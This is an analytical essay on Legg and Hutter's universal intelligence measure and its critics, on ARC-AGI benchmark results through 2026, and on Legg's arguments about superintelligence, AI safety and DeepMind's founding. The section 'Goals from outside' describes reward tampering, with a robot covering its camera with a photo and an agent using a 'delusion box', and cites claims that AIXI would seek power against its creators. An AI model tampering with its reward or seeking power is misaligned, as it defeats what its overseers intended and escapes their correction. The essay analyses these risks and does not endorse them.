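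The rat is a good argument against Goertzel's division but not against Wang, who only requires the agent to cope with a shortage. The claim that limits are superfluous is also doubtful, because it assumes that a slow agent will score lower. In Legg and Hutter's framework it won't, since the environment always waits for the next action. A chess program that takes a thousand years over each move has the same Υ as one that plays the same moves in a second, although it would lose every tournament game on time.

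Legg and Hutter wrote that an agent with unlimited time can try possible solutions one by one, which takes very little intelligence. They were discussing attempts made in the environment. But an agent that simulates all those attempts before it acts is doing the same search internally, and this doesn't lower its Υ score.

A tester could let the environment keep running while the agent thinks and treat silence as an action. The score would then measure a program running on a particular computer, so a faster processor could raise it. This would change the definition, but it would probably improve it for comparing machines that have to act in the world.

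Performance and efficiency are arguably still worth measuring separately. Legg and Hutter say that a key goal of AI is to get the most intelligence from each unit of computation, and tracking that requires a separate measure of performance. Genewein and colleagues cite one such estimate, that the computation needed to train a model to the level of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has fallen about threefold a year.

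### Skill, or the ability to acquire it?

Υ does measure one kind of efficiency, because an agent that needs less experience to learn an environment usually collects more reward there. Legg and Hutter suggest calling such an agent "data efficient". The AI researcher François Chollet put this kind of efficiency at the centre of his definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

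Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can buy it. They can build in the knowledge themselves or supply enough training data to cover almost every situation. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it got and how far it had to generalise. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average over a set of tasks of

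skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty is the share of the solution that comes from neither the training nor the system's built-in knowledge. If a program has the whole solution built in, the difficulty is zero and the program scores zero for that task. A giant table can therefore come close to the highest possible Υ and still score zero on Chollet's measure.

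Suppose two programs reach the same skill in a new game, facing the same difficulty. Both start with a tenth of the information in the solution. The first needs experience worth another tenth, and the second needs experience worth half. Chollet's formula divides by the sum of starting information and experience, which is 0.2 for the first program and 0.6 for the second, so the first scores three times as high. Chollet measures these quantities with Kolmogorov complexity, so his formula, like Legg's, is uncomputable and depends on a reference machine.

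Chollet's measure differs from Υ mainly in how it treats prior knowledge. Υ gives an agent full credit for whatever it knows at the start, while Chollet counts that knowledge against it. His measure suits a researcher evaluating a learning method, but it is less suitable for predicting what a machine will be able to do, because knowledge is useful wherever it came from. It can also give strange results. A doctor who works out the cause of a new disease from two cases could score lower than a student who needs ten, because the doctor knew more to begin with.

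### What the ARC tests measure

Chollet's paper came with a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The puzzles require only basic knowledge that people acquire early, such as what an object is and how to count, and the rules vary so that memorising old puzzles is little help.

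ARC Prize, a non-profit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, runs the tests and has made two harder versions. It chooses tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. When it announced the second version, ARC Prize (2025) said that AGI will have arrived when the organisation can find no more such tasks.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and is closer to Legg and Hutter's framework because the agent has to act. It plays unfamiliar games on a 64 by 64 grid with 16 colours, without instructions or a stated goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number a first-time human player needed (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). An agent gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

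Scores rose from under 1% to 100% in nine months. The March and July figures below come from Zeng and colleagues, the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | frontier models at launch | 0.51% | – |
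| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. According to ARC Prize, it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan moves.

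The software around the model makes a large difference to its score. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on GPT-5.6 of also preserving its reasoning between requests and condensing long histories. Zeng and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened in the game, and plan with it. On the public games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model.

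In Legg and Hutter's terms, none of these scores belongs to the model, because an agent is a rule for choosing actions from the whole history. A model that keeps its reasoning and one that loses it are therefore different agents, so their scores can differ.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2, which still uses static puzzles, have also risen sharply. The best competition entry in 2025 got 24.03%, and Faisal reports a winning score of 91.25% in December 2026. Entries have to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry near the top of the public leaderboard that uses an open language model with 176 billion parameters. The entry scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. Without training on the test games, it learns each ARC-AGI-3 game by testing ideas in short bursts of actions and recording in files which rules it has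 confirmed or ruled out.

Machines can now learn these games as efficiently as people by ARC's scoring, but they might not match people on Chollet's formula. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions an agent takes in the game, but not what it already knew, and language models are trained on far more text than any person has read. Nobody knows how much of that text is relevant to the puzzles. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, so large-scale pretraining may help a great deal, although the systems also differ in other ways.

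ARC-AGI-3 is in some ways closer to Υ than to Chollet's definition, because it rewards fast learning in unfamiliar environments and doesn't lower scores for prior knowledge. Unlike Υ, the ARC scale changes between versions. When machines master one version, ARC Prize looks for tasks they still fail, and it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but scores on different versions can't be compared directly.

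### Goals from outside

In ARC-AGI-3, the agent has to work out what counts as winning, but Υ depends on a reward signal from the environment. Legg concedes that the framework "would become meaningless" if the agent had complete control over its rewards. He suggests the human equivalent might be taking the perfect drug.

In the mathematics the reward comes from outside the agent, but in practice the agent may be able to tamper with it. Suppose a cleaning robot gets its reward from a camera that checks whether the floor looks clean. Cleaning the floor earns 80% of the maximum reward, but taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens earns all of it. Υ would give a robot that used the photograph a higher score than one that cleaned. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent change its own observations, and argued that a reward-maximising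 agent would use it.

A defender of the formula could say that the robot with the photograph is the more intelligent one, because it found a better way to get what its makers told it to get. This seems right, since the fault is in the reward. But it means that an agent with a high Υ may not do what anyone wanted. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter say that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it.

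Other critics say that an agent that can't choose its goals is only a powerful optimiser. Legg answers that people may not choose their most basic goals either. Someone may decide to become a scientist or a rock star because of a biological drive for status, and someone else may become a teacher because of a drive to care for children. He knows that such explanations are controversial and doesn't defend them, since his argument depends only on the possibility that people with fixed basic motives could still choose their careers. He thinks it is probably better for people to set a machine's main objective.

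Legg's reply leaves open whether a reward signal can express every goal. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, conjectured that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the usual results on when preferences take this form rely on Markov assumptions, which don't hold in the theory of AIXI. Their version of AIXI instead maximises a utility function of the whole history. Orseau's earlier knowledge-seeking agent, which fits this scheme, values surprise and so explores without any reward.

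Wyeth and Hutter are particularly interested in histories that end early. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between two actions at every step. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by ½, the second by ¼, and so on. Always taking action 1 is then worth 1, while always taking action 2 is worth ⅔.

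If we now subtract 3 from every reward, the safe action gives −2 and the dangerous one −1. If the game could never end, the agent's preference would stay the same, because every plan would lose the same amount. But here the safe plan becomes worth −2 and the dangerous plan −⅓, so the agent should prefer the dangerous one, which will probably end its losses quickly. With ordinary rewards, whether the agent seeks or avoids its own death depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. A utility function lets the designer state the value of an early ending directly.

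This work changes AIXI more than it changes Υ. If the test judged each agent by its own utility function, every agent could pass, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Even a stone maximises one that rewards lying still. A common test therefore needs goals from outside the agent. It could average over many utility functions as well as many environments, but someone would then have to decide how to weight the functions.

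### An agent inside its world

Legg and Hutter treat the agent and the environment as separate systems that only exchange signals. A real agent, however, is part of the world it acts in. It runs on hardware that can break, and it may need to predict events that depend on its own decisions. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the study of such agents *embedded agency*.

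AIXI is a clear example of the problem. It considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of those environments can contain it. It could consider the hypothesis that no reward will follow if a certain computer is smashed, but it can't represent the fact that this computer is doing its thinking. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove criticisms like this formally, concentrating on a version of AIXI that also predicts its own actions.

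*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also from 2025, applies a similar idea to groups of agents. Its agents predict both what they will observe and what they will do, so they can be uncertain about themselves. This matters when two agents run similar programs. Suppose each can cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

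An agent that treats its own choice as separate from the rest of the world will always defect, because defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other agent does. But an agent that thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will make the same choice will cooperate, because it expects a reward of 2.7 from cooperating (0.9 × 3) and 1.4 from defecting (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5). The paper shows that agents of this second kind can reach forms of cooperation that the first kind cannot, and that idealised versions of them can make consistent predictions about each other.

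These are mostly problems for AIXI as an ideal. Υ can score any fixed rule for choosing actions, including the rule that a fragile robot follows. It has a problem when the environment can change the agent's program, because there is then no fixed rule to score. In 2012, Orseau and Ring proposed scoring a starting program of limited length, which the environment runs and may alter. Their version also takes computing time into account, because the environment determines how fast the program runs. This definition is more realistic, but it gives up the clean separation between agent and environment that made Legg and Hutter's formula so short.

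### Every computable world, or ours?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general because people can't imagine most of the problems they are unable to solve. He repeated this in a December 2025 interview. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it learns. He called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thought this was true of the human brain and of today's large AI models.

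LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, because he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He agreed that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said this would be hopelessly inefficient for most problems. He also calculated that brains can compute only a vanishingly small share of the possible functions from what someone sees to a yes-or-no answer. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so if each is either on or off, there are 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ such functions. About 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits would be enough to describe all the connections in a brain, so brains can compute at most 2 to the power 3.2 × 10¹⁵ of them.

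The calculation is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. Almost all of those functions have no pattern, so the only way to describe one is to list its answer for every possible input. No physical machine could compute more than a tiny share of them. Υ gives each patternless function almost no weight, for the same reason that the usual No Free Lunch theorems don't apply to it.

Better evidence for LeCun's view comes from simple tasks that people do badly. Chollet's 2019 paper notes that people are good at finding a short route through a set of points but worse than a simple rule of thumb at finding a long one, although the two tasks have almost the same description. Similarly, a short program could shuffle the million pixels of an image in a fixed way. This would add little to the complexity of the environment, but a person could no longer see anything in the picture. This kind of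 specialisation made Legg and Hutter doubt that people would score very highly.

Hassabis's claim is too strong if taken literally. If the brain is computable, it can't learn everything computable, even with unlimited time, memory and data, because for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence that it fails to predict. The brain may be able to run any program, given enough paper, but learning also requires finding the right program from the evidence. Hassabis's distinction between general and universal intelligence is easier to defend, since a system can learn an impressive range of things without coming close to AIXI.

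An ideal can be a useful standard even if nobody reaches it. But a measure covering all computable worlds may give a lot of credit for skills that no one will ever need, such as making sense of images whose pixels have been shuffled. For choosing a machine to work among people, it would make more sense to weight environments by how likely the machine is to encounter them. The scores would then no longer be neutral between people and other possible minds, and that neutrality was one of Legg and Hutter's main aims.

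### Which objections change the definition?

Some of these critics could accept every score the formula gives and object only to calling them a measure of intelligence. They include Block, Searle, those who say an intelligent agent must choose its own goals, and LeCun, who objects to the word "general". Legg reasonably replies that people who feel "full of energy" don't mean quite what physicists mean by energy, and that this does physics no harm. He also says that the astronomer Simon Newcomb accepted that aeroplanes moved around in the air but denied that they were flying, while everyone else extended the word to cover machines.

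The other critics want different scores:

| Objection | What would have to change |
|---|---|
| Intelligence means coping with limited resources | The environment keeps running while the agent thinks, or the score includes the cost of computation |
| Intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills | The score takes account of prior knowledge and experience |
| The agent may tamper with its reward | The score depends on the intended goal, not on the signal the agent receives |
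| The agent is part of its world | The test scores a starting program that the environment runs and can alter |
| Most computable worlds are irrelevant to us | Environments that resemble ours get more weight |

The objection about the thinker in the dark room falls between the two groups, because it leaves the formula unchanged but requires rules for connecting an agent to the test. Legg's comparison with energy doesn't answer the objections in the table, because Wang and Chollet have precise ideas of their own about what to measure and aren't defending everyday usage. A machine that ranks high on Υ could rank low by their standards.

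## The thesis's case for taking machine superintelligence seriously

A definition of machine intelligence has little practical importance unless someone can build very intelligent machines. Legg discusses that possibility in the last chapter of his thesis. He chose the title *Machine Super Intelligence* to be provocative. He writes that the subject was almost taboo among AI researchers in 2008, and that they assured the public that the most intelligent computer was perhaps as smart as an ant. They had reason to be cautious. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Progress was far slower, and funding agencies made deep cuts.

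Legg argues that superintelligence is possible, that some way of building it might work in the foreseeable future, and that the effects would be immense. He doesn't try to show that it will arrive, or when. But if his claims are right, even a small probability of its arrival is a good reason to start preparing.

### Brains and better hardware

Legg disputes the common belief that machines can only be strictly logical and can never outdo their makers. He points out that programs already played chess and backgammon better than any person, and that one had been proven to play perfect draughts. Others thought that people had some special ingredient, such as a non-physical consciousness. Legg calls this a form of vitalism, the old belief that living things depend on something beyond physics. He admits that nobody can rule out such an ingredient until someone builds an intelligent machine without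 it.

If the brain is a machine, Legg sees no reason to think it is the best one possible. It weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 25 watts, which suits an animal that has to move around. A large supercomputer could fill a room twice the size of a basketball court and use 10 megawatts, 400,000 times as much power. The brain's parts are also slow. Legg compares axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, with the wires on a microchip of the time:

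| | Axon | Chip wire | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | about 1 micrometre | 45 nanometres | 20 times thinner |
| Signal speed | up to 75 metres per second | 300 million metres per second | 4 million times faster |
| Signals per second | a few hundred at most | 4 billion | 20 million times as many |

Legg takes the chip's signal speed to be the speed of light in a vacuum. Signals in real wires are slower, but the gap between chip and brain would still be enormous. The comparison shows that evolution did not push the brain's parts to the limits of physics, but Legg acknowledges that it doesn't show anyone can design a better brain.

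Legg estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations per second, ten times as many as the fastest supercomputer of 2008. If that computer used 10 megawatts, the brain does about 4 million times as much work per watt. A reader raised the brain's low power use in a comment on Legg's 2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (vetta.org). Legg replied that a processor's power use rises with the square of its speed. A hundred processors at a tenth of the speed therefore use as much power as one at full speed and do ten times the work. He thought the brain saved energy in the same way, by having many slow parts.

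Speed also matters less for Υ than for Legg's argument, because a faster brain would score higher only if it used the extra time to choose better actions. The things brains do badly are stronger evidence for his case. Even the most gifted savant can't store information as fast or as accurately as a computer, and machines could copy knowledge directly from one to another instead of teaching it.

### Scaling down AIXI

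Legg describes three ways people might develop intelligent machines. The one closest to his own work was to find a version of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, that ran efficiently on a real computer. Several projects had tried this, including his and Hutter's learning rule, but he says none came close to the power of the theory.

Legg had proved that no simple program can learn every computable sequence, so he suggested looking for one that could efficiently predict sequences that don't take too long to compute. Nobody knew how best to define such sequences, let alone how to learn them quickly.

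He added that the right theoretical insight might suddenly advance neural networks, Bayesian networks or any of a dozen other techniques. He thought such breakthroughs were too rare and unpredictable for anyone to estimate their odds.

### Simulating the neocortex

Another approach was to copy the brain, but nobody understands how it works, and no instrument could record all the neurons in a sizeable area along with their changing connections. Legg replies that programmers don't need to understand the brain to simulate it. If they reproduce the basic units faithfully and connect them correctly, he argues, the simulation will behave like the original.

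Researchers building an artificial intelligence could also leave out much of the brain. The system wouldn't need to control breathing or hunger, and people without a cerebellum, a large part of the brain that helps with movement and timing, are still intellectually capable. Legg thought the key was the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles perception, language and planning, together with two smaller structures connected to it.

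The neocortex has much the same six layers throughout, which suggests that one learning mechanism does many jobs. Researchers rewired the brain of a newborn ferret so that signals from its eyes went to the area that normally processes sound, and that area learned to process the visual signals. In people blind from birth, unused visual areas can help with reading braille. If there is a single mechanism, a researcher who understood it in one part of the neocortex would understand much of the rest.

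Two projects had already started simulating cortex. The Blue Brain project in Switzerland was modelling a column of rat cortex and checking the model against living tissue. IBM researchers had simulated a network the size of a mouse's neocortex, with 8 million neurons and 50 billion synapses (the connections between neurons), at a seventh of real speed. By Legg's figures, a human neocortex has about 2,000 times as many synapses, so simulating one at full speed in the same way would take about 14,000 times the computing power.

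Legg's estimate for the brain is a separate calculation. The human cortex has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and neurons can fire about 100 times a second:

10¹⁴ synapses × 100 signals per second = 10¹⁶ operations per second

This assumes that every neuron fires at that rate and that each signal crossing a synapse counts as one operation. If neurons fired once a second on average, the answer would be 10¹⁴. If simulating what happens at a synapse took 100 operations, the answer would be 10¹⁸. Legg calls the estimate crude. He says that molecular neuroscientists tend to think the true figure is much higher, while some theoretical neuroscientists think it could be lower. He adds that nobody will know until a simulation produces intelligence.

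He then considers how much an error in the estimate would matter. The fastest computer performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, and he expected one that could perform 10¹⁶ within a few years. If the estimate was 100 times too low, the wait would be about ten years longer. This is a good answer to anyone who thought the necessary hardware was centuries away, but it doesn't address the software. A computer with enough power for a brain would still need a program that works like one to be useful.

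### Evolving intelligence

Evolution produced human intelligence, so Legg thought a computer might be able to do the same. Evolution took billions of years, but he saw ways to save time. Getting from single cells to multicellular life took about 3 billion years, and programmers could skip that stage by giving the agent a ready-made virtual body. They could also select directly for intelligence, whereas natural evolution favours whatever spreads an animal's genes, and intelligence only sometimes helps with that.

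This requires a way to score each agent, and Legg proposed basing it on universal intelligence. The agents would start with trivial problems and gradually face harder ones, while still having to solve the easy ones so that their abilities stayed general. He said that nobody knew how well this would work. A good score has to improve steadily as the agents get closer to the goal, and Υ might not, because learning to handle another complex environment adds so little to the total.

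It would also take a lot of computing power. AIQ, the test that Legg and Veness later built, used a billion actions to score each agent. At that rate, testing 1,000 agents in each of 1,000 generations would take 10¹⁵ actions. Legg thought lack of computing power was perhaps the biggest problem, and suggested asking volunteers to lend their computers, as they had for the search for extraterrestrial life.

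A population also tends to fill up with close relatives of its best member and then stop improving. One remedy is to keep the agents different from one another, but two neural networks can look quite different and still compute the same function, and no general procedure can tell whether two programs are equivalent in this way. Legg and Hutter had developed methods that instead keep a wide spread of scores in the population. These had worked on some difficult optimisation problems, but nobody had tried them on evolving programs or neural networks.

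Legg concludes only that it isn't obvious that every approach will fail. This is enough to show that we can't be certain superintelligence is impossible, but not to establish how likely it is. The three approaches also share some obstacles, such as the need for computing power, so having three improves the odds of success less than it would if their chances were independent.

### Why prepare before it looks likely?

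Legg's argument about the effects of machine superintelligence relies on the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

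The argument depends on how quickly the improvements get harder. Suppose the first redesign takes a year. If each later one takes half as long as the last, any number of redesigns will fit into two years. If each takes twice as long, the tenth will take 512 years. The thesis doesn't discuss this, but Legg did in a 2011 interview with the online forum LessWrong. He said that self-improvement could be very fast or impossible, because even the best algorithms might gain less and less from extra computing power. He thought it more likely that the people who built a human-level machine would first scale it well beyond human level, and that the machine would then start to improve itself.

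Even without an intelligence explosion, the effects could be very large. Legg pointed out that people dominate other animals through intelligence, not strength or speed. He expected superintelligence to bring either great wealth or some kind of nightmare. He also argued that societies settle ethical questions slowly, citing the centuries of debate over racial and gender equality. If they waited until intelligent machines seemed very likely, he thought, it would be too late to think the issues through.

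In a 2008 discussion of AI safety in which Legg took part, a commenter compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. The comparison doesn't fit Legg's case well, because he thought human-level AI was more likely than not within a few decades. A better objection to the thesis's call to start now is that early preparation may not achieve much. In a 2011 interview, Legg said that some theoretical work was useful, but that "an abstract analysis of the issues is going to be very shaky" until people understood what kind of machine they were dealing with, which suggests that much of the work can't be done yet.

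### Power and goals

This argument depends only modestly on the formal theory. Legg quotes Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely, but thinks it too pessimistic, because power only "amplifies intention". A superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power because, by definition, it could achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments.

The rewards set those goals, and Υ measures how well the agent pursues them, whether or not they are good. An agent with a very high score would probably learn to make a poison as readily as a medicine if the poison earned the reward. People therefore can't rely on a machine becoming kinder as its score rises.

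"By definition" is slightly too strong, because the score covers all computable environments and people live in only one. A machine could also score highly without having access to anything important. Legg's warning doesn't depend on the formula, since Good had made much the same argument without it. The formula does help with Legg's other aim, to show that researchers could study superintelligence scientifically before it existed.

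Legg thought the leading organisation working on safety was perhaps the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute included a paper by Hutter in its core reading, and Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with it, was investigating whether AIXI theory could help with safety. Legg noted that its main researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had written a good deal about "Friendly AI", meaning AI that is reliably safe for people, but had published none of it in mainstream peer-reviewed journals.

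### The dispute with Yudkowsky

Online, Legg was more critical of the institute's strategy. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described realising that his early plans for AI would have been disastrous. He decided not to write any code until he knew that the result would be safe. He argued that rival projects were no excuse for taking risks, because even the most careful project could still kill everyone.

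Legg objected in the comments. He thought that solving AI safety would take longer than building the first powerful AI, and that anyone who tried it without a concrete design would miss important things. He also thought Yudkowsky's group was unlikely to finish first, because it was small and had set itself a harder problem than its rivals while allowing itself fewer methods. Most researchers Legg spoke to thought the idea of AI safety was "nuts". He would therefore prefer a machine that would *probably* kill everyone to one that almost certainly would, and summed up his position as "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI".

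Yudkowsky answered that safety was not something to add to a finished design. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, said there was no point in getting there faster with a plan unless one knew it led somewhere good.

Legg and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how much safety a project loses by hurrying. Suppose all the other projects would end in disaster. A cautious team with a perfectly safe design and a 5% chance of finishing first gives humanity a 5% chance of avoiding disaster. A faster team with a 30% chance of finishing first and a 30% chance of being safe gives it a 9% chance. But if hurrying reduces the faster team's chance of being safe to 10%, the total falls to 3%. Legg was right that a perfect design is no help if it comes too late. Yudkowsky's reply is strong if partial safety measures hardly work, but neither had evidence about how well they work.

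The following year Legg proposed an alternative on his blog. *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes his view that the institute was "betting on one horse", and such a restricted one that it would almost certainly lose. He wanted an organisation that acted like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress.

He had also questioned whether anyone could prove an AI friendly. Artir (2016), in *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, says that Legg once thought he had a sketch of a proof that this was impossible, but it turned out not to be solid. The thesis proves that nobody can prove a sufficiently powerful predictor to be powerful, and Artir suggests that someone might still find a similar proof about safety. A reader replied that one could take the machine's power as given and try to prove that *if* it is powerful, it is safe.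 That seems right, and Legg's theorem doesn't rule it out. The reader also pointed out that people trust their laptops not to burst into flames, even though they have no proof.

### Dates and probabilities

The thesis gives no date for human-level AI, but Legg had been predicting one since 1999. TIME reported in 2023 that he was a software engineer when he first forecast a 50% chance of it by 2028, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Legg gave a slightly different account on his blog at the end of 2009, writing that his prediction for the past ten years had been 2025. When he worked out the probabilities more carefully, 2025 was still the most likely year, but the average was 2028 because he gave some weight to the 2030s. He was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

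Carl Shulman, who also wrote about AI risk, objected to the 90% figure. He said that others with similar expertise, such as the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed with Legg, and that Legg needed to explain why they were wrong. Legg answered that very few people followed neuroscience, AI and the growth of computing power together. Those he had asked roughly agreed with him, he said, though he admitted they were probably not a fair sample. He also doubted that cognitive science would be much help.

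Shulman's objection was good, and Legg gave a wider range in the LessWrong interview, with a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. That leaves a probability of at least 20% outside his earlier range. Yet at the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that his forecast had not changed.

The interviewer also asked about the risk of human extinction from badly designed AI. Legg put the chance of extinction within a year or so of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. He thought prolonged suffering was unlikely, since a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently. He thought much more money should go into reducing the risk, but saw a larger obstacle in how few researchers took it seriously.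 He feared that by the time they did, companies and governments might panic and start an arms race.

Legg had combined these worries in a London talk on 31 October 2009. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes the last slide. Legg expected that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and a fair understanding of how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would be working on brain-like designs, and those with promising results would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster, but nobody would have a practical theory of Friendly AI.

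### How the routes and dates have held up

None of the three routes, as Legg described them, produced the leading models of late 2026, which are neural networks that start by learning to predict text, most of it written by people. In the thesis, Legg listed neural networks among the techniques that might suddenly advance and considered them as one possible form for evolved agents, but he missed the importance of that text. In his three routes, a scaled-down AIXI would learn from its own experience, a simulated cortex would copy the brain's wiring, and evolved agents would learn in virtual worlds.

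He came closer in his 2009 post, where he guessed that within ten years, deep belief networks (an early kind of deep neural network) and related methods would do the job of the cortex in a general AI. He named the wrong kind of network, but was right to look to machine learning instead of waiting for neuroscientists to explain the cortex. He was less accurate in saying that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was finding the right algorithms. Much of the later progress came from training fairly simple networks with far more computation.

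The hardware arrived roughly when Legg expected. A supercomputer reached 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2011. He had predicted 10¹⁸ by about 2020, and a machine first reached that speed on the standard benchmark in 2022.

At the end of 2011 he also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 separate programs could do most of these things. DeepMind's Gato combined vision, language and control of a robot arm in one network in 2022, but it couldn't process sound.

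The Halloween slide was right about safety. In 2023 Legg told TIME there was a 70% chance that by 2028 he and others would solve the problem of making powerful AI behave as intended, so even by his optimistic account the problem was still unsolved.

His forecast for human-level AI is harder to judge. He predicted that sceptics would deny it when it happened, but he did not claim that it had happened by 2025. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he later kept the same odds and year for a machine that could do the cognitive tasks most people typically do.

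The LessWrong interviewer had asked Legg for a milestone after which he would expect human-level AI within five years. Legg suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from what it perceived, and apply its understanding of one game to another. GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in December 2026, meets much of this description. But the games all use a small coloured grid, and the score doesn't show whether learning one game helped with the next.

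## How far the idea shaped DeepMind's goal

When Legg suggested that milestone in 2011, he was already running a company that would soon attempt part of it. DeepMind first became known for a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score. The experiment resembles the formula for universal intelligence, with games as the environments and points as the reward, but the resemblance alone is weak evidence that the formula inspired it. Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis had designed video games for a living, and researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, had worked with agents, environments and rewards long before Legg wrote his thesis. Either background could have led to the same experiment.

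### The meeting at University College London

In October 2009 the events site Upcoming (2009) listed a London talk by Legg, probably the one that ended with his Halloween slide. He planned to start with what intelligence is and how to formalise it, then cover Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI, and then ask whether studying the brain could help in building an AI. So Legg was presenting the mathematics and the neuroscience as parts of one project before DeepMind existed. The listing doesn't show whether Hassabis was in the audience.

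The fullest account of the founding is Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). According to Pan's chapter-by-chapter summary of the book, which has the same title, Hassabis and Legg met in 2009 at the Gatsby unit, where Legg was a postdoc. Hassabis had just finished a doctorate in neuroscience at the same university and was looking for people who took artificial general intelligence seriously. They founded DeepMind the next year with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's younger brother.

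Hassabis had been thinking about how to build intelligence for much longer. UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine* says that as a Cambridge student in 1994 he was already convinced that formal logic could not be the whole answer. In *Book Review*, the reviewer millicosm says that Hassabis had decided to build AGI by the end of his doctorate. If these accounts are right, Legg cannot have given him the goal.

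Legg gave Hassabis access to potential investors. He took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI, and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel, who invested in DeepMind. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", as quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*. Legg's thesis had won a prize from people in those circles, so it may have helped DeepMind get started for reasons unrelated to his formula for intelligence.

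Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours. A biography of Legg might well give his ideas a larger role.

### What the founders said they wanted

DeepMind's early motto was "Solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". In *Book Review*, aibookreview notes that this was an unusual way to talk in 2010. The motto makes sense only if intelligence is a single ability that works on many problems. Legg and Hutter define it that way, but most people who believed in AGI would have said the same.

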